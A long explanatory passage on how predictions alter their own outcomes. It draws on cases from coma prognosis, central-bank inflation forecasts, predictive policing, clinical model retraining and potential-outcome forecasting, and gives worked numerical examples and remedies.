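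The doctors continued to treat the 20 patients whom the test wrongly predicted would recover, so those mistakes are easy to see. The hospital could therefore learn from its records that the test is too optimistic, but never that it is too pessimistic.

This affects a lot of research. *The semi-quantitative cardiac arrest brain ischemia (CABI) score for magnetic resonance imaging* (2025) tests a way of using brain scans to predict recovery after cardiac arrest. Doctors withdrew life support from 63 of the 90 patients, nearly always because they thought the neurological prognosis was poor. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* (2026) covers 69 patients whose doctors withdrew life support because of their prognosis. Of these patients, 68 died in hospital. The death rate is close to 100 percent because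 life support was withdrawn, so it isn't evidence that the prognoses were right.

Researchers could exclude these patients or assume the worst about all of them, but both choices introduce bias. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, instead asked experts what would have happened. They studied 2,391 comatose patients at one centre in Pittsburgh, of whom 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. Another 1,431 died without anyone finding out whether they could have recovered. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of them because of the neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest, and the researchers included them because doctors might have treated them less intensively.

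In the whole group, 26 percent had a good outcome. If all 1,431 had been able to recover, that figure would have been 86 percent, and the records alone are not enough to narrow the range.

Thirty-eight experts reviewed the cases in groups of three or four. Each expert independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive if life support had continued.

| Chance of recovery | At least one expert thought it was this high | Every expert thought it was this high |
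|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 (64%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% or more | 443 (31%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% or more | 203 (14%) | 18 (1%) |

The 64 percent is the share of patients for whom the most optimistic expert saw at least a 1 percent chance of recovery, not the share who would have recovered. The median estimate was below 1 percent. Even so, a few percent of 1,431 patients is a lot of people, and the experts disagreed in almost half of the cases about whether the chance reached 1 percent.

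Nobody can check these estimates, because they concern outcomes that never happened. The experts knew that the patients had died and had trained in hospitals where doctors withdraw life support, so they may have been too pessimistic. Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and the experts gave all of them a good chance of recovery. This shows that the experts can recognise patients who are likely to recover, but not whether they can tell a 1 percent chance from a 5 percent one.

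A more direct approach is to study patients whose doctors kept life support going. *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma three days after cardiac arrest. The study excluded anyone whose doctors had withdrawn life support in the first four weeks. After a year, 33 patients had at most a moderate disability, and the other 68 were severely disabled or dead.

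The researchers looked at four warning signs: missing eye reflexes, a severely abnormal EEG (a recording of the brain's electrical activity), no response in the brain to nerve stimulation, and a high blood level of a protein that damaged nerve cells release. In the first week, some signs were unreliable on their own. Eye reflexes were missing in 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well, and the EEG was severely abnormal in 2 of 19. One patient did well despite two signs. By the end of the second week, 16 patients had two or more signs, and none of them did well.

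These results are reassuring about careful, repeated testing. Goetze and colleagues also cite a Korean registry and an Italian study that found no false positives for any recommended pair of tests, in settings where withdrawal played little or no part. But finding no recoveries among only 16 patients is compatible with a true recovery rate of up to about 20 percent.

The researchers also examined 39 patients whom they had excluded because doctors withdrew life support early. Their test results were as bad as or worse than those of patients who did poorly with continued care. Goetze and colleagues see this as evidence that the withdrawals were not premature, since patients who could have recovered should have had results more like those of patients who did. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because if doctors took the test results into account when deciding, the patients from whom they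 withdrew life support would have bad results even if the tests were sometimes wrong. Of the excluded patients, 48 percent had no brain response to nerve stimulation. Only three of the patients who stayed on life support and had the test in the second week had no response, which is too few to show what would have happened to the excluded patients with continued care.

The German and American findings are compatible because they concern prognoses made at different times. Guidelines recommend waiting at least 72 hours before making a prognosis. In Pittsburgh, half of the withdrawals for neurological reasons came within 76 hours of the cardiac arrest, and a quarter within 37 hours. A prognosis based on several tests in the second week may rarely be wrong, while one based on a single early test is wrong more often. If doctors withdraw treatment because of a mistaken early prognosis, the mistake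 is never discovered.

Some hospitals could provide better evidence. *Hyperacute Cytokine Kinetics and Early Interleukin-10 Elevation as Predictors of Neurological Outcome* describes one in Seoul that withdraws life support only for organ donation, and did not withdraw it from any patient in the study. A patient there who is wrongly given a poor prognosis can survive and show that it was wrong. But Elmer and colleagues caution that doctors may still treat patients less intensively if they expect them to die, so the prognosis may still affect even these records.

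### A sensible forecaster who looks irrational

Economists often test forecasters with the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, which fits a straight line to past forecasts and outcomes:

outcome = intercept + slope × forecast + error

If a forecaster wants to minimise squared error and the forecast doesn't affect the outcome, a regression of outcomes on forecasts should have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. A slope of 0.5 would mean that when the forecast is 1 point higher, the outcome is only half a point higher on average, so less extreme forecasts would have been more accurate. When forecasters fail this test, economists usually conclude that they used their information badly or deliberately erred on one side because they consider errors in that direction less serious.

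Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu offer a third explanation. If a policymaker reacts to the forecast and the forecaster is unsure how strongly, the best forecast is biased even for a forecaster who cares only about squared error.

The central bank from earlier is aiming at 2 percent inflation. As before, s is the average inflation to expect if the bank does nothing, and the noise has a variance of 1. This time the bank's committee is split, and it is equally likely to do nothing or to move inflation by the whole gap between the forecast and the target. The staff can't tell which it will do.

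Let s be 4. If the staff forecast 3⅓, inflation will average 4 if the committee does nothing and 2⅔ if it acts. The overall average is 3⅓, so the forecast is unbiased. Its expected squared error is 1.44, of which 0.44 comes from not knowing what the committee will do.

If the staff forecast 3.2 instead, inflation will average either 4 or 2.8, and 3.4 overall. The forecast is now 0.2 too low on average, which adds 0.04 to the expected squared error. But the committee's possible move is smaller, so the amount it adds to the error falls from 0.44 to 0.36. The total expected squared error is 1.40, the lowest the staff can achieve. They accept a small bias because a forecast nearer the target makes inflation more predictable.

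| s | Best forecast | Average inflation | Average miss (inflation minus forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | -0.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 3.4 | +0.2 |
| 6 | 4.4 | 4.8 | +0.4 |

A regression on these figures has a slope of 1.17 and an intercept of -0.33. An economist would tell the staff that their forecasts are too close to 2 percent and should be more spread out. If the staff did this, the committee would make bigger moves and the squared error would rise.

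In this example the bank takes the forecast at face value, as the inflation to expect if it does nothing. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu are more interested in a bank that understands how its staff make forecasts and can work back to s. Suppose such a bank offsets either 60 or 140 percent of the gap between s and the target, with equal probability. Inflation then averages 2 percent whatever s is. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's formulas imply that the staff would forecast 2.4 when s is 0 and 1.6 when s is 4, because they know how the bank will interpret each number. The bank can work out s exactly from every forecast, even though the slope of the regression is zero and the forecasts are therefore worthless by the usual test.

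The slope can be steep, nearly flat or negative under other assumptions about the bank. The bias appears only if the bank reacts to the forecast and the staff are unsure how it will react.

### The Federal Reserve's inflation forecasts

Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu compare their model with the Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook forecasts of inflation four quarters ahead. For each quarter from 1980 to 2019, they calculate the average error and the regression slope over the preceding ten years.

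The forecasts were biased for long periods, and the direction of the bias changed. The model can explain this because staff who shade their forecasts towards the target will forecast too low when inflationary pressure is above the target and too high when it is below.

The slope changed even more. It was around 1 from the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, dipped, and returned to 1 by the end of the 1990s. By the mid-2000s it was clearly negative, and for roughly the last ten years of the period it was indistinguishable from zero. Other economists had already noticed that the forecasts failed tests of rationality from about 2005, and interpreted this as a breakdown in rationality. But in Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu's model, the slope could also flatten because the bank started pursuing its target more aggressively, if its staff were unsure enough about how the bank would respond.

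They acknowledge that other explanations are possible, since many other things affect inflation and the errors in forecasting it. This caveat is important because the model can produce almost any slope, so a slope that fits is weak evidence for it. They also don't measure how uncertain the staff were about policy in each period. Because each ten-year window overlaps almost completely with the next, the series contains only about five separate decades of data.

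A better test would check whether the bias is smaller in periods when the staff had good reason to know what the committee would do. If Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu are right, it should be. Until someone runs this test, an auditor who finds a biased forecast of something that policymakers control shouldn't assume that the forecaster is incompetent, or that the forecaster is blameless.

### What to ask for beyond accuracy

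An auditor should first ask what people did with the predictions. For a medical model, she needs the share of patients in each risk group who received the treatment, before and after the hospital introduced the model. The model can have an AUC of 0.74 whether the policy based on it helps or harms patients, and she can't tell which without the treatment rates.

She should also ask for the outcomes, both overall and for each group. In the first hospital, checking the death rate would have shown that it rose from 20 to 30 percent. Yet van Amsterdam and colleagues found that American and European regulators' guidance on monitoring medical AI concentrated on predictive performance.

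Another useful number is how many cases could have proved the prediction wrong. Suppose a hospital reports that a coma test has never given a false positive in 90 poor prognoses. If doctors withdrew life support every time, none of those cases could have proved the test wrong, and the hospital should report the false positive rate as unknown. If instead ten families had insisted on continuing life support and one of those patients had recovered, the recovery rate among the ten would be 10 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. Even this rate may be misleading, because families may be more likely to insist when they see signs of improvement.

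For forecasts such as inflation, forecasters should record the response they assume and the outcome they expect without it. Suppose a central bank's staff write down that they expect inflation of 4 percent if the committee does nothing, but forecast 3.2 percent because it may act. The committee does nothing, and inflation is 4.1 percent. An auditor can then see that 0.8 of the 0.9-point miss came from the committee's decision and 0.1 from everything else.

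Finally, she should ask for a comparison with people who didn't use the predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial like the school trials described earlier, with doctors randomly assigned to have access to the model or not. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the death rate from 20 to 30 percent, a trial would need about 290 patients in each group if their outcomes were independent. Patients of the same doctor tend to have similar outcomes, so the trial would need more, perhaps twice as many. Many hospitals could recruit that many patients, particularly if they worked together.

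## Updating a model on outcomes it has influenced

People judge a forecast by its record. Users also rely on that record to decide how far to trust the next forecast, and data scientists add the recorded outcomes to the data for the next model. Both groups make a retrospective process mistake if they overlook how earlier forecasts affected those outcomes.

### Credibility loops and outcome loops

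King and Mertens describe two feedback loops that can follow when a prediction influences its outcome. In a credibility loop, users trust a source more because their own actions made its predictions correct. In an outcome loop, the affected outcomes become data for the next forecasts.

Suppose a company gives its new sales staff a personality test to predict who will sell the most. The test is worthless, but the sales manager doesn't know this and gives the high scorers slightly better territories. They sell 10 percent more than the others. The next year he trusts the test more and gives the new high scorers all the best territories, and they sell 30 percent more. In this credibility loop, the test seems to have become more accurate, although only the manager's behaviour has changed.

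An outcome loop forms if the test's publisher uses the sales figures to revise the scoring. If most of the high scorers happened to be extroverts, the figures will show extroverts selling more, and the publisher will give extroversion more weight. King and Mertens warn that these loops can reinforce whatever made people trust a prediction in the first place, including prejudice. If the original test had favoured men, the publisher would have sales figures that seemed to justify favouring them.

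The manager can break the credibility loop by ignoring the sales figures once he understands how they arose. The outcome loop is harder to break because the publisher still has the figures in its data and may not know who had which territory.

### A worked retraining example

Suppose a city's health department forecasts how many hygiene violations it will record in a district each month, and uses the forecast to decide how many inspectors to send. Complaints from customers produce 10 recorded violations a month. The inspectors find more, and the number they find is half the forecast:

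recorded violations = 10 + 0.5 × forecast

The first forecast is 10, based on years when the department sent no inspectors. Each month, the data scientists retrain the model, which here means replacing the forecast with the latest recorded figure.

| Month | Forecast | Recorded violations | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
| 2 | 15 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 17.5 | 18.75 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 19.375 | 0.625 |

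The restaurants are as clean as they were at the start, but the forecast error halves every month, so the model seems to be learning about the district. The forecasts approach 20, where inspectors find 10 violations, customers report another 10, and the department records the 20 it forecast. The data then show no error, although the department would record only 10 violations if it stopped using forecasts.

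A forecast of 20 correctly predicts how many violations the department will record if it keeps sending inspectors this way, but it is misleading as a description of the restaurants. Someone who compared this district with an equally clean one that had no inspectors would see 20 violations in this district and 10 in the other, and might conclude that this district's restaurants were twice as bad.

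How the forecasts grow depends on the coefficient of 0.5. If it were 1.2, the forecasts would be 10, 22, 36.4 and 53.7, and would keep growing without limit, or in practice until the department had no more inspectors to send. If it were 1, each forecast would be 10 higher than the last.

Retraining can also lead to a useful forecast. The central bank discussed earlier closes half the gap between the forecast and its 2 percent target. If its staff first forecast 4 percent inflation and then replace each forecast with the inflation that followed, their next forecasts will be 3, 3.5 and 3.25 percent. The forecasts will approach 3⅓ percent, which fully accounts for the bank's response.

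### When retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out general conditions under which repeated retraining converges. They start from a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that results from using a model with settings θ. The health department's model has only one setting, its forecast, so D(10) is a record of 15 violations and D(20) is a record of 20.

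The map's sensitivity, ε, limits how strongly the model can affect the data. If the settings change by some distance, the data change by at most ε times that distance. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues measure the change in the data with the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance the data points would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the health department, each extra violation in the forecast adds 0.5 to the record, so ε is 0.5.

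A model is at a stable point if no other setting would fit the data it produces any better. Retraining then returns the same model. The retraining rule is:

next model = the model with the lowest average loss on D(current model)

The loss is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between forecast and outcome. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if the following conditions hold:

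1. The loss is strongly convex. For any given data, it curves upwards by at least a fixed amount, γ, as the settings move away from their best value. Each data set therefore has one clear best model.
2. The loss is smooth. If a setting or a data point changes by one unit, the slope of the loss changes by at most a fixed amount, β. A small change in the data therefore can't make a very different model the best one.
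3. The sensitivity ε is less than γ/β, so the model's effect on the data is weak enough for the other two conditions to contain it.

The proof bounds the effect of a change in the model's settings after one round of retraining. If the settings change by a distance d, the data change by at most εd. That changes the slope of the loss by at most βεd, which moves the best settings by at most βεd/γ. If ε is less than γ/β, this bound is smaller than d, so each round reduces the distance to the stable point to at most εβ/γ of its previous value.

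The health department meets all three conditions. With squared error, the loss is (outcome - forecast)², and its slope is 2(forecast - outcome). Changing the forecast or the outcome by 1 changes the slope by 2, so β and γ are both 2 and their ratio is 1. Since ε is 0.5, each round must at least halve the distance to 20, and the forecasts of 10, 15, 17.5 and 18.75 halve it each time.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues also show that convergence can fail if any one of the conditions is not met. One of their counterexamples has the same form as the health department's formula, with a coefficient of 1 or more. In another, the outcome is 1 if the forecast is below ½ and 0 otherwise, so a small change in a forecast near ½ can flip the outcome, and the retrained forecasts alternate between 1 and 0 forever.

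Suppose a hospital treats patients only if their predicted risk of a complication is above 20 percent, and the risk is 30 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it. The first model predicts 30 percent, so doctors treat the patients and 10 percent have the complication. A model retrained on those outcomes predicts 10 percent, so doctors stop the treatment and the rate goes back to 30 percent. No single forecast of the rate would be correct, because the forecast determines whether patients are treated. If the hospital keeps retraining the model this way, every second group of patients will miss a treatment that works.

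The theorem assumes that the data depend only on the current model. As Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, the basic framework has no memory, so a population responds to each model as if it were the first. This assumption would be wrong for the health department if years of inspections had driven the worst restaurants out of business.

The theorem also assumes unlimited data in each round. With real data, random variation keeps the forecasts moving around the stable point. If the district's monthly figure typically varied by 4 violations through chance, the forecasts would eventually be about 4.6 violations away from the stable point of 20, typically.

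A team can make retraining more stable by keeping older data. Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) prove in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* that retraining with data from earlier rounds can reach a stable point in a broader class of problems, and they found faster convergence in experiments on standard test problems. Suppose the central bank overreacts by offsetting 120 percent of the gap. After a first forecast of 4, retraining on only the latest outcome gives forecasts of 1.6, 4.5, 1.0 and 5.2, which swing more widely each round. Averaging the last two outcomes gives forecasts of 1.6, 3.0, 3.6, 2.4 and 2.8, which eventually settle near 2.9.

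But convergence doesn't correct a process mistake. The health department would still reach 20 if it averaged its last two outcomes. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data people see at a stable point don't challenge their existing model.

### Patrols that follow their own records

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies a feedback loop that can occur even if the forecast affects only where officers are present to record crime, not how much crime there is.

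In a simple model of predictive policing, one officer covers two areas, and an urn of red and black balls represents the crime records, with one colour for each area. Each day, someone draws a ball, puts it back, and sends the officer to the area of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the urn gains another ball of the same colour. The area with more recorded crime therefore gets more visits. The aim is for each area's share of visits to match its share of crime.

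If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits each receives settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and on luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely, including one that sends nearly all patrols to one area. Ensign and colleagues prove that if an officer has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in the first area and an 11 percent chance in the second, the second area will eventually receive practically all the patrols. Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give it about 52 percent. Each visit to the second area is slightly more likely to add a ball, and each added ball makes later visits there more likely.

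This result holds only if officers' own discoveries are the only data. Police also record crimes that residents report, and these don't depend on where the officer goes. If the urn gives reports and discoveries equal weight, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the second area 53.6 percent of patrols, which is close to its fair share. But they assume that reports reflect the true crime rate and that patrols don't influence reporting, and they suspect these assumptions make the problem look smaller than it is.

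They also ran simulations based on Oakland, California. They took the two areas with the most recorded incidents (609 and 379) and used estimates of drug use to set the true rates at 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. In proportion to those rates, the first area should have received 56.7 percent of patrols, but it ended up with all of them when the model was updated only on discoveries. With equally weighted reports, the formula gives it about 60 percent. When they simulated a year of patrols with PredPol, a commercial crime-forecasting program, its forecasts varied widely between runs and didn't settle at the right shares.

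Ensign and colleagues' evidence for a runaway loop consists of a mathematical proof about urns, along with simulations that start from real records. They did not observe such a loop in a police department's patrols.

To correct the loop, they propose discarding some of the officers' discoveries before retraining. If an area gets 90 percent of the visits, the department throws away 90 percent of the incidents that officers discover there. Suppose officers make 100 visits to two areas and find a crime on half of them:

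| | First area | Second area |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 90 | 10 |
| Crimes discovered | 45 | 5 |
| Share of records kept | 10% | 90% |
| Records kept, on average | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The retained records correctly show equal crime rates. In the simulations, this correction brought both the urn and PredPol to about the right shares, though PredPol's forecasts remained noisy. The department doesn't need access to the program's code, because it changes only the data it feeds in. When the data include residents' reports, the department keeps them all and filters only the discoveries.

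The correction accounts for how often officers visit an area, but not for what they do there. If they record minor offences in one area and ignore them in the other, the retained records will still be biased. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction may fail if recorded crime doesn't reflect actual crime.

### Clinical models that learn from their own alarms

*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when clinicians act on imperfect predictions and so change the outcomes in future data. According to Gower-Winter and Krempl, the paper shows that a model's false positive rate rises if clinicians rely on it too heavily and the model is later updated on data from patients for whom it made predictions.

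In an invented example, a hospital sees 1,000 patients each year, 100 of whom have a condition that is hard to confirm. Doctors trust the model completely and record the condition in every patient it flags. They also find the patients it missed. Each retrained model flags as many patients as were recorded with the condition the year before.

| Year | Alarms | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Recorded cases |
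|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 80 | 20 | 120 |
| 2 | 120 | 85 | 35 | 135 |
| 3 | 135 | 88 | 47 | 147 |

The actual false positive rate among the 900 healthy patients rises from 2.2 to 5.2 percent. The rate calculated from the hospital's records is zero every year, because doctors recorded every false alarm as a real case.

Adam and colleagues based their finding on simulations, and they assumed that a prediction changes the outcome only if it is wrong. Their result is a good reason to check, before retraining a model, how much doctors rely on its alarms, but it doesn't show how fast false positives rise in real hospitals. If doctors confirmed every diagnosis independently, false alarms would not enter the data as real cases.

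A model that helps patients can also make the data less reliable for fitting its successor. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley et al., 2020) examines naive updating, which means fitting a new model to recent outcomes without accounting for what people did because of the old one. The paper gives a mathematical counterexample in which naive updating makes a better type of model appear worse.

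In the counterexample, a person's risk rises smoothly with two measurements. The first model crudely divides people into a high-risk half and a low-risk half and predicts the same risk for everyone in each half. The second uses logistic regression, which has the right form to describe the original risk, but the data scientists fit it to outcomes that occurred after people had acted on the first model's scores.

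Suppose the people acting on the scores are doctors who treat only the high-risk half. A patient just below the dividing line has a risk of 45 percent. A patient just above it would have had a risk of 55 percent, but treatment lowers that to 30 percent. Risk now drops at the line, so a formula in which risk rises smoothly can't fit the data. Someone who compared the two models' errors might return to the crude one, even though the problem was in the data.

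Liley and colleagues prove with this counterexample that naive updating can make a better model look worse. The counterexample contains no hospital data, so it doesn't show how often this happens in practice.

### Remedies and their costs

The remedies differ in cost and in what they can recover:

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Record which predictions people used | Storage and some staff time | Doesn't correct anything by itself |
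| Keep a group in which nobody uses predictions | The group loses any benefit from them | May be unethical |
| Reweight the data | Noisier estimates | Can't replace cases that nobody recorded |
| Model the action taken | Detailed records of what people did | Needs similar cases that received different actions |

Every organisation that retrains a model should keep the old predictions and note who used them, because this takes little effort and the other remedies are much harder without it. Between the health department's first and second months, the forecast rose from 10 violations to 15, and the number recorded rose from 15 to 17.5. Someone who has both sets of numbers can calculate that each extra forecast violation added 0.5 to the number recorded, and that complaints alone would have produced 10.

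Random variation of 4 violations a month would hide this in a single district. An average over 100 similar districts would give a coefficient of 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.1, provided nothing else changed between the two months. The department needs to keep the early records in particular, because once the forecast has settled at 20 it no longer varies, and new data contain no information about the coefficient. The department could also record whether each violation came from a complaint or an inspector, and train a model on the complaints alone.

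Keeping a group in which nobody uses the predictions gives a more direct answer, but the department misses more violations. Suppose it has 200 such districts and sends no inspectors to 10 of them, chosen at random, for a year. It would record about 10 violations a month in each, and could estimate the average to within about 0.6. But inspectors would have found another 10 a month in each, so the department would miss 1,200 in all. If it stopped after three months, it would miss 300 and could estimate the average only to within about 1.1.

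King and Mertens point out that people often need to use predictions before a controlled study is feasible, and a hospital could not ethically ignore reliable warnings about some patients just to collect data that the predictions hadn't influenced.

Reweighting costs less because it uses data an organisation already has. Ensign and colleagues note that a police department could keep all its records and weight each one in inverse proportion to how often police visit the area. If one of two areas gets 90 percent of visits, each discovery there counts as 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and each discovery in the other area counts as 1/0.1, or 10. A few chance discoveries in the second area can then change the result a lot. The department has to start reweighting before the loop sends every patrol to the first area, because there would then be no records from the second to reweight.

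*When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes two ways earlier decisions can affect the data used to update a model. They can determine which cases enter the data, as when a lender sees repayments only from applicants whose loans it approved. They can also change the outcomes themselves, as when a higher interest rate leads a borrower to default. Weighting cases by their chance of entering the data deals with the first problem but not the second, because a default caused by the interest rate is still recorded as a default.

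For the second problem, Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a lender could predict default at a given interest rate. Similarly, the health department could predict recorded violations for a given number of inspections. If 10 violations would be recorded without any inspections, and each inspection finds one more on average, the model should predict 20 violations with ten inspections.

The department can learn this only if similar districts get different numbers of inspections. It could ensure that by adding or removing a few inspections at random, which would do less harm than leaving whole districts uninspected.

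Modelling the action also doesn't account for people changing their behaviour in response to the model itself. Kehrenberg and colleagues warn that loan applicants may change their payment patterns to get a better score, which is harder to correct for than the effect of the interest rate. The health department would have the same difficulty if restaurants worked out what triggered an inspection and cleaned their kitchens just before one was due.

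## Forecasting the outcome of each possible action

For most forecasts that people use to choose an action, the forecaster can correct this mistake by predicting what would happen under each action the user is considering, rather than what will happen. Predicting violations for a given number of inspections is one example.

### Potential outcomes

A potential outcome is the outcome a case would have under a specified action, whether or not anyone takes that action. When a doctor decides whether to admit a pneumonia patient, the patient has two: Y¹ if the doctor admits her, and Y⁰ if the doctor sends her home. Let D be 1 if the doctor admits her and 0 otherwise. The outcome that actually occurs is

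Y = D × Y¹ + (1 - D) × Y⁰

Zezulka and Genin use this formula to explain what is wrong with ordinary forecasts. To predict Y, a standard model also has to predict D from past practice. Its forecast therefore mixes the patient's prospects with the doctors' habits.

In the Pittsburgh pneumonia study, the researchers assumed that a patient with a low risk of death in hospital would also have a low risk at home. That was wrong for patients with asthma, whose risk was low because they received intensive care. The death rates below are invented, on the assumption that doctors' decisions within each group had nothing to do with how ill the patient was.

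| | Admitted in the past | Death rate if admitted | Death rate if sent home | Ordinary forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 95% | 5% | 25% | 6% |
| No asthma | 50% | 8% | 12% | 10% |

The ordinary forecast is the average of the two death rates, weighted by how often doctors took each action. For asthma patients, it is 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 25 = 6 percent.

Suppose 200 patients arrive, half of them with asthma, and the hospital has 100 beds. If doctors give the beds to the patients with the highest ordinary forecast, they admit those without asthma, of whom 8 die, and send the asthma patients home, where 25 die, for a total of 33 deaths. The per-action forecasts lead to the opposite decision, because a bed lowers the risk of death by 20 percentage points for an asthma patient and by only 4 for the others. If doctors admit the asthma patients, 5 of them die in hospital and 12 of the others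 die at home, for a total of 17 deaths.

Zezulka and Genin suggest that doctors could admit anyone whose risk of death at home is above a threshold. This works here, but doctors would also give a bed to a patient whose risk is 60 percent both at home and in the hospital. They need both numbers to see that admission would not improve the patient's chance of survival.

### Efficiency and need in job training

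Employment services face a similar choice. Some policymakers want to withhold training from the workers at highest risk of long-term unemployment because they think the training would be wasted. Others want to train those workers first because they need it most. An ordinary risk score can't settle the disagreement because it doesn't estimate how much training would help.

Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution*, tested both policies in a simulation. Using records of people who registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003, they first estimated how six kinds of programme affected each person's chance of long-term unemployment. Vocational training and computer courses each lowered it by about 11 percentage points on average, and language courses by about 5. Job search and employment programmes raised it by 2 to 3 points.

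They then allocated places to 32,148 people under two rules. Under one rule, the highest-risk people get places first, which is how the employment service in Flanders decides whom to contact. Under the other, based on an Austrian proposal, people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk go first. In the version below, each person gets the programme with the best estimated effect for them among those that still have places.

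| Places | Who comes first | Long-term unemployment | Gap between women and men |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in 2003 | Highest risk | 38.6% | 3.2 points |
| As in 2003 | Middle risk | 38.6% | 3.4 points |
| Five times as many | Highest risk | 34.6% | 0.9 points |
| Five times as many | Middle risk | 34.6% | 1.2 points |

In the original records, the gap was 3.9 points. Withholding training from the highest-risk workers, who stood to gain the most from good programmes, did not improve efficiency. People who care about the total benefit and those who care about the neediest could therefore accept the same rule.

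Choosing the right programme for each person mattered more than the order of the queue. Compared with random assignment, matching people to programmes lowered long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points with the existing number of places and 3.7 points with five times as many.

These estimated gains are probably too large. The simulation uses the same estimates to choose each person's programme and to calculate the result, so it favours programmes whose effects it overestimates. It also assumes that training would work as well with five times as many places. If a course helps one worker mainly by letting her take a job that another would have got, expanding it would achieve much less.

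Helping the neediest may not be the most efficient choice elsewhere either. Zezulka and Genin cite an analysis of randomised trials in which the people at highest risk often did not benefit most. Forecasts for each action would not end the dispute in such cases, but both sides would know how much efficiency is lost by helping the neediest.

### Predicting the effect of a new rule

To estimate results like these, Zezulka and Genin combine three quantities for each group and action, and add up the products:

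share of people in the group × share of the group who will get the action × outcome rate under that action

The first and last come from existing records, and the middle one from the proposed rule. If the pneumonia hospital planned to admit only patients without asthma, it could calculate before sending anyone home that the overall death rate would be 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 8 = 16.5 percent, or 33 deaths in 200 patients.

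The middle quantity is a guess about how people will act. If doctors ignored the rule for a fifth of the asthma patients and found beds for them, the death rate in that group would be 21 percent and the total would be 29 deaths. The calculation also assumes that the mix of patients stays the same and that each action works as well as before.

### What the method requires

*Medical world models in healthcare* (2026) lists three main conditions under which records of past cases can support a forecast for each possible action: positivity, exchangeability and consistency.

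Positivity means that some comparable people received each action. It would fail in the pneumonia case if doctors had sent every asthma patient to intensive care, because the records would contain nothing about asthma patients at home. Even in the invented table, only 5 in 100 asthma patients went home. If one of those five died, the 95 percent confidence interval for the death rate at home would run from below 1 percent to about 72 percent.

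*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) explains what records can establish without assumptions about the people who received a different action. Among 100 asthma patients, doctors sent 5 home, and those 5 had a death rate of 25 percent. They contribute 1.25 percentage points to the death rate that would result if everyone went home. Nobody knows how many of the other 95 would have died at home, so that rate could be anything from 1.25 to 96.25 percent. The range is 95 points wide because 95 percent of the patients did not go home. By the same reasoning, the death rate if everyone were admitted is between 4.75 and 9.75 percent.

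If we make the mild assumption that admission never kills a patient who would have survived at home, the death rate at home must be at least 6 percent, which is the ordinary forecast. Doctors who treated that forecast as the risk at home would be using the lowest value that risk could have.

Exchangeability means that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, those who received one action had the same prospects as those who received another. It fails if an unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome.

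Consistency requires a well-defined action, and "admit" is not well defined if it could mean admission to intensive care or to an ordinary ward. Suppose seven-eighths of the admitted asthma patients went to intensive care, where 4 percent died, and the rest went to a ward, where 12 percent died. The average death rate is 5 percent, but a hospital whose intensive care unit is full should not expect that rate.

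For actions that unfold over time, *From Static Risk to Dynamic Trajectories* (2026) distinguishes a fixed sequence of treatments from a policy that adapts to the patient. "Give this drug for a year" and "give this drug whenever her blood pressure is above 140" are different actions, and a patient may do well under one and badly under the other.

### Blind spots in clinical models

Many clinical models that people use to choose treatments don't meet these conditions. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) describes "causal blind spots" in three common ways of handling treatment: including it as a predictor, restricting the data to treated or untreated patients, and ignoring treatment.

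When a model includes treatment as an input, a doctor can enter "yes" or "no" and compare the results, but the comparison can mislead her. In New Zealand, researchers built a model called PREDICT from the records of more than 400,000 people. For one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication, it gives an 11 percent risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If the doctor changes the medication entry to "no", the predicted risk falls to 8 percent.

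Van Geloven and colleagues think the likely reason is that earlier episodes of high blood pressure, which the model leaves out, led doctors to prescribe the medication and also raised the risk. As an invented example, suppose women with such episodes have a risk of 17 percent without medication and 14 percent with it, while other women have a risk of 5 percent without it and 2 percent with it. If three-quarters of the women on medication had earlier episodes, compared with a quarter of the rest, the average risk is 11 percent with medication and 8 percent without. The medication lowers every woman's risk by 3 points, but in the model it would appear to raise it by 3 points.

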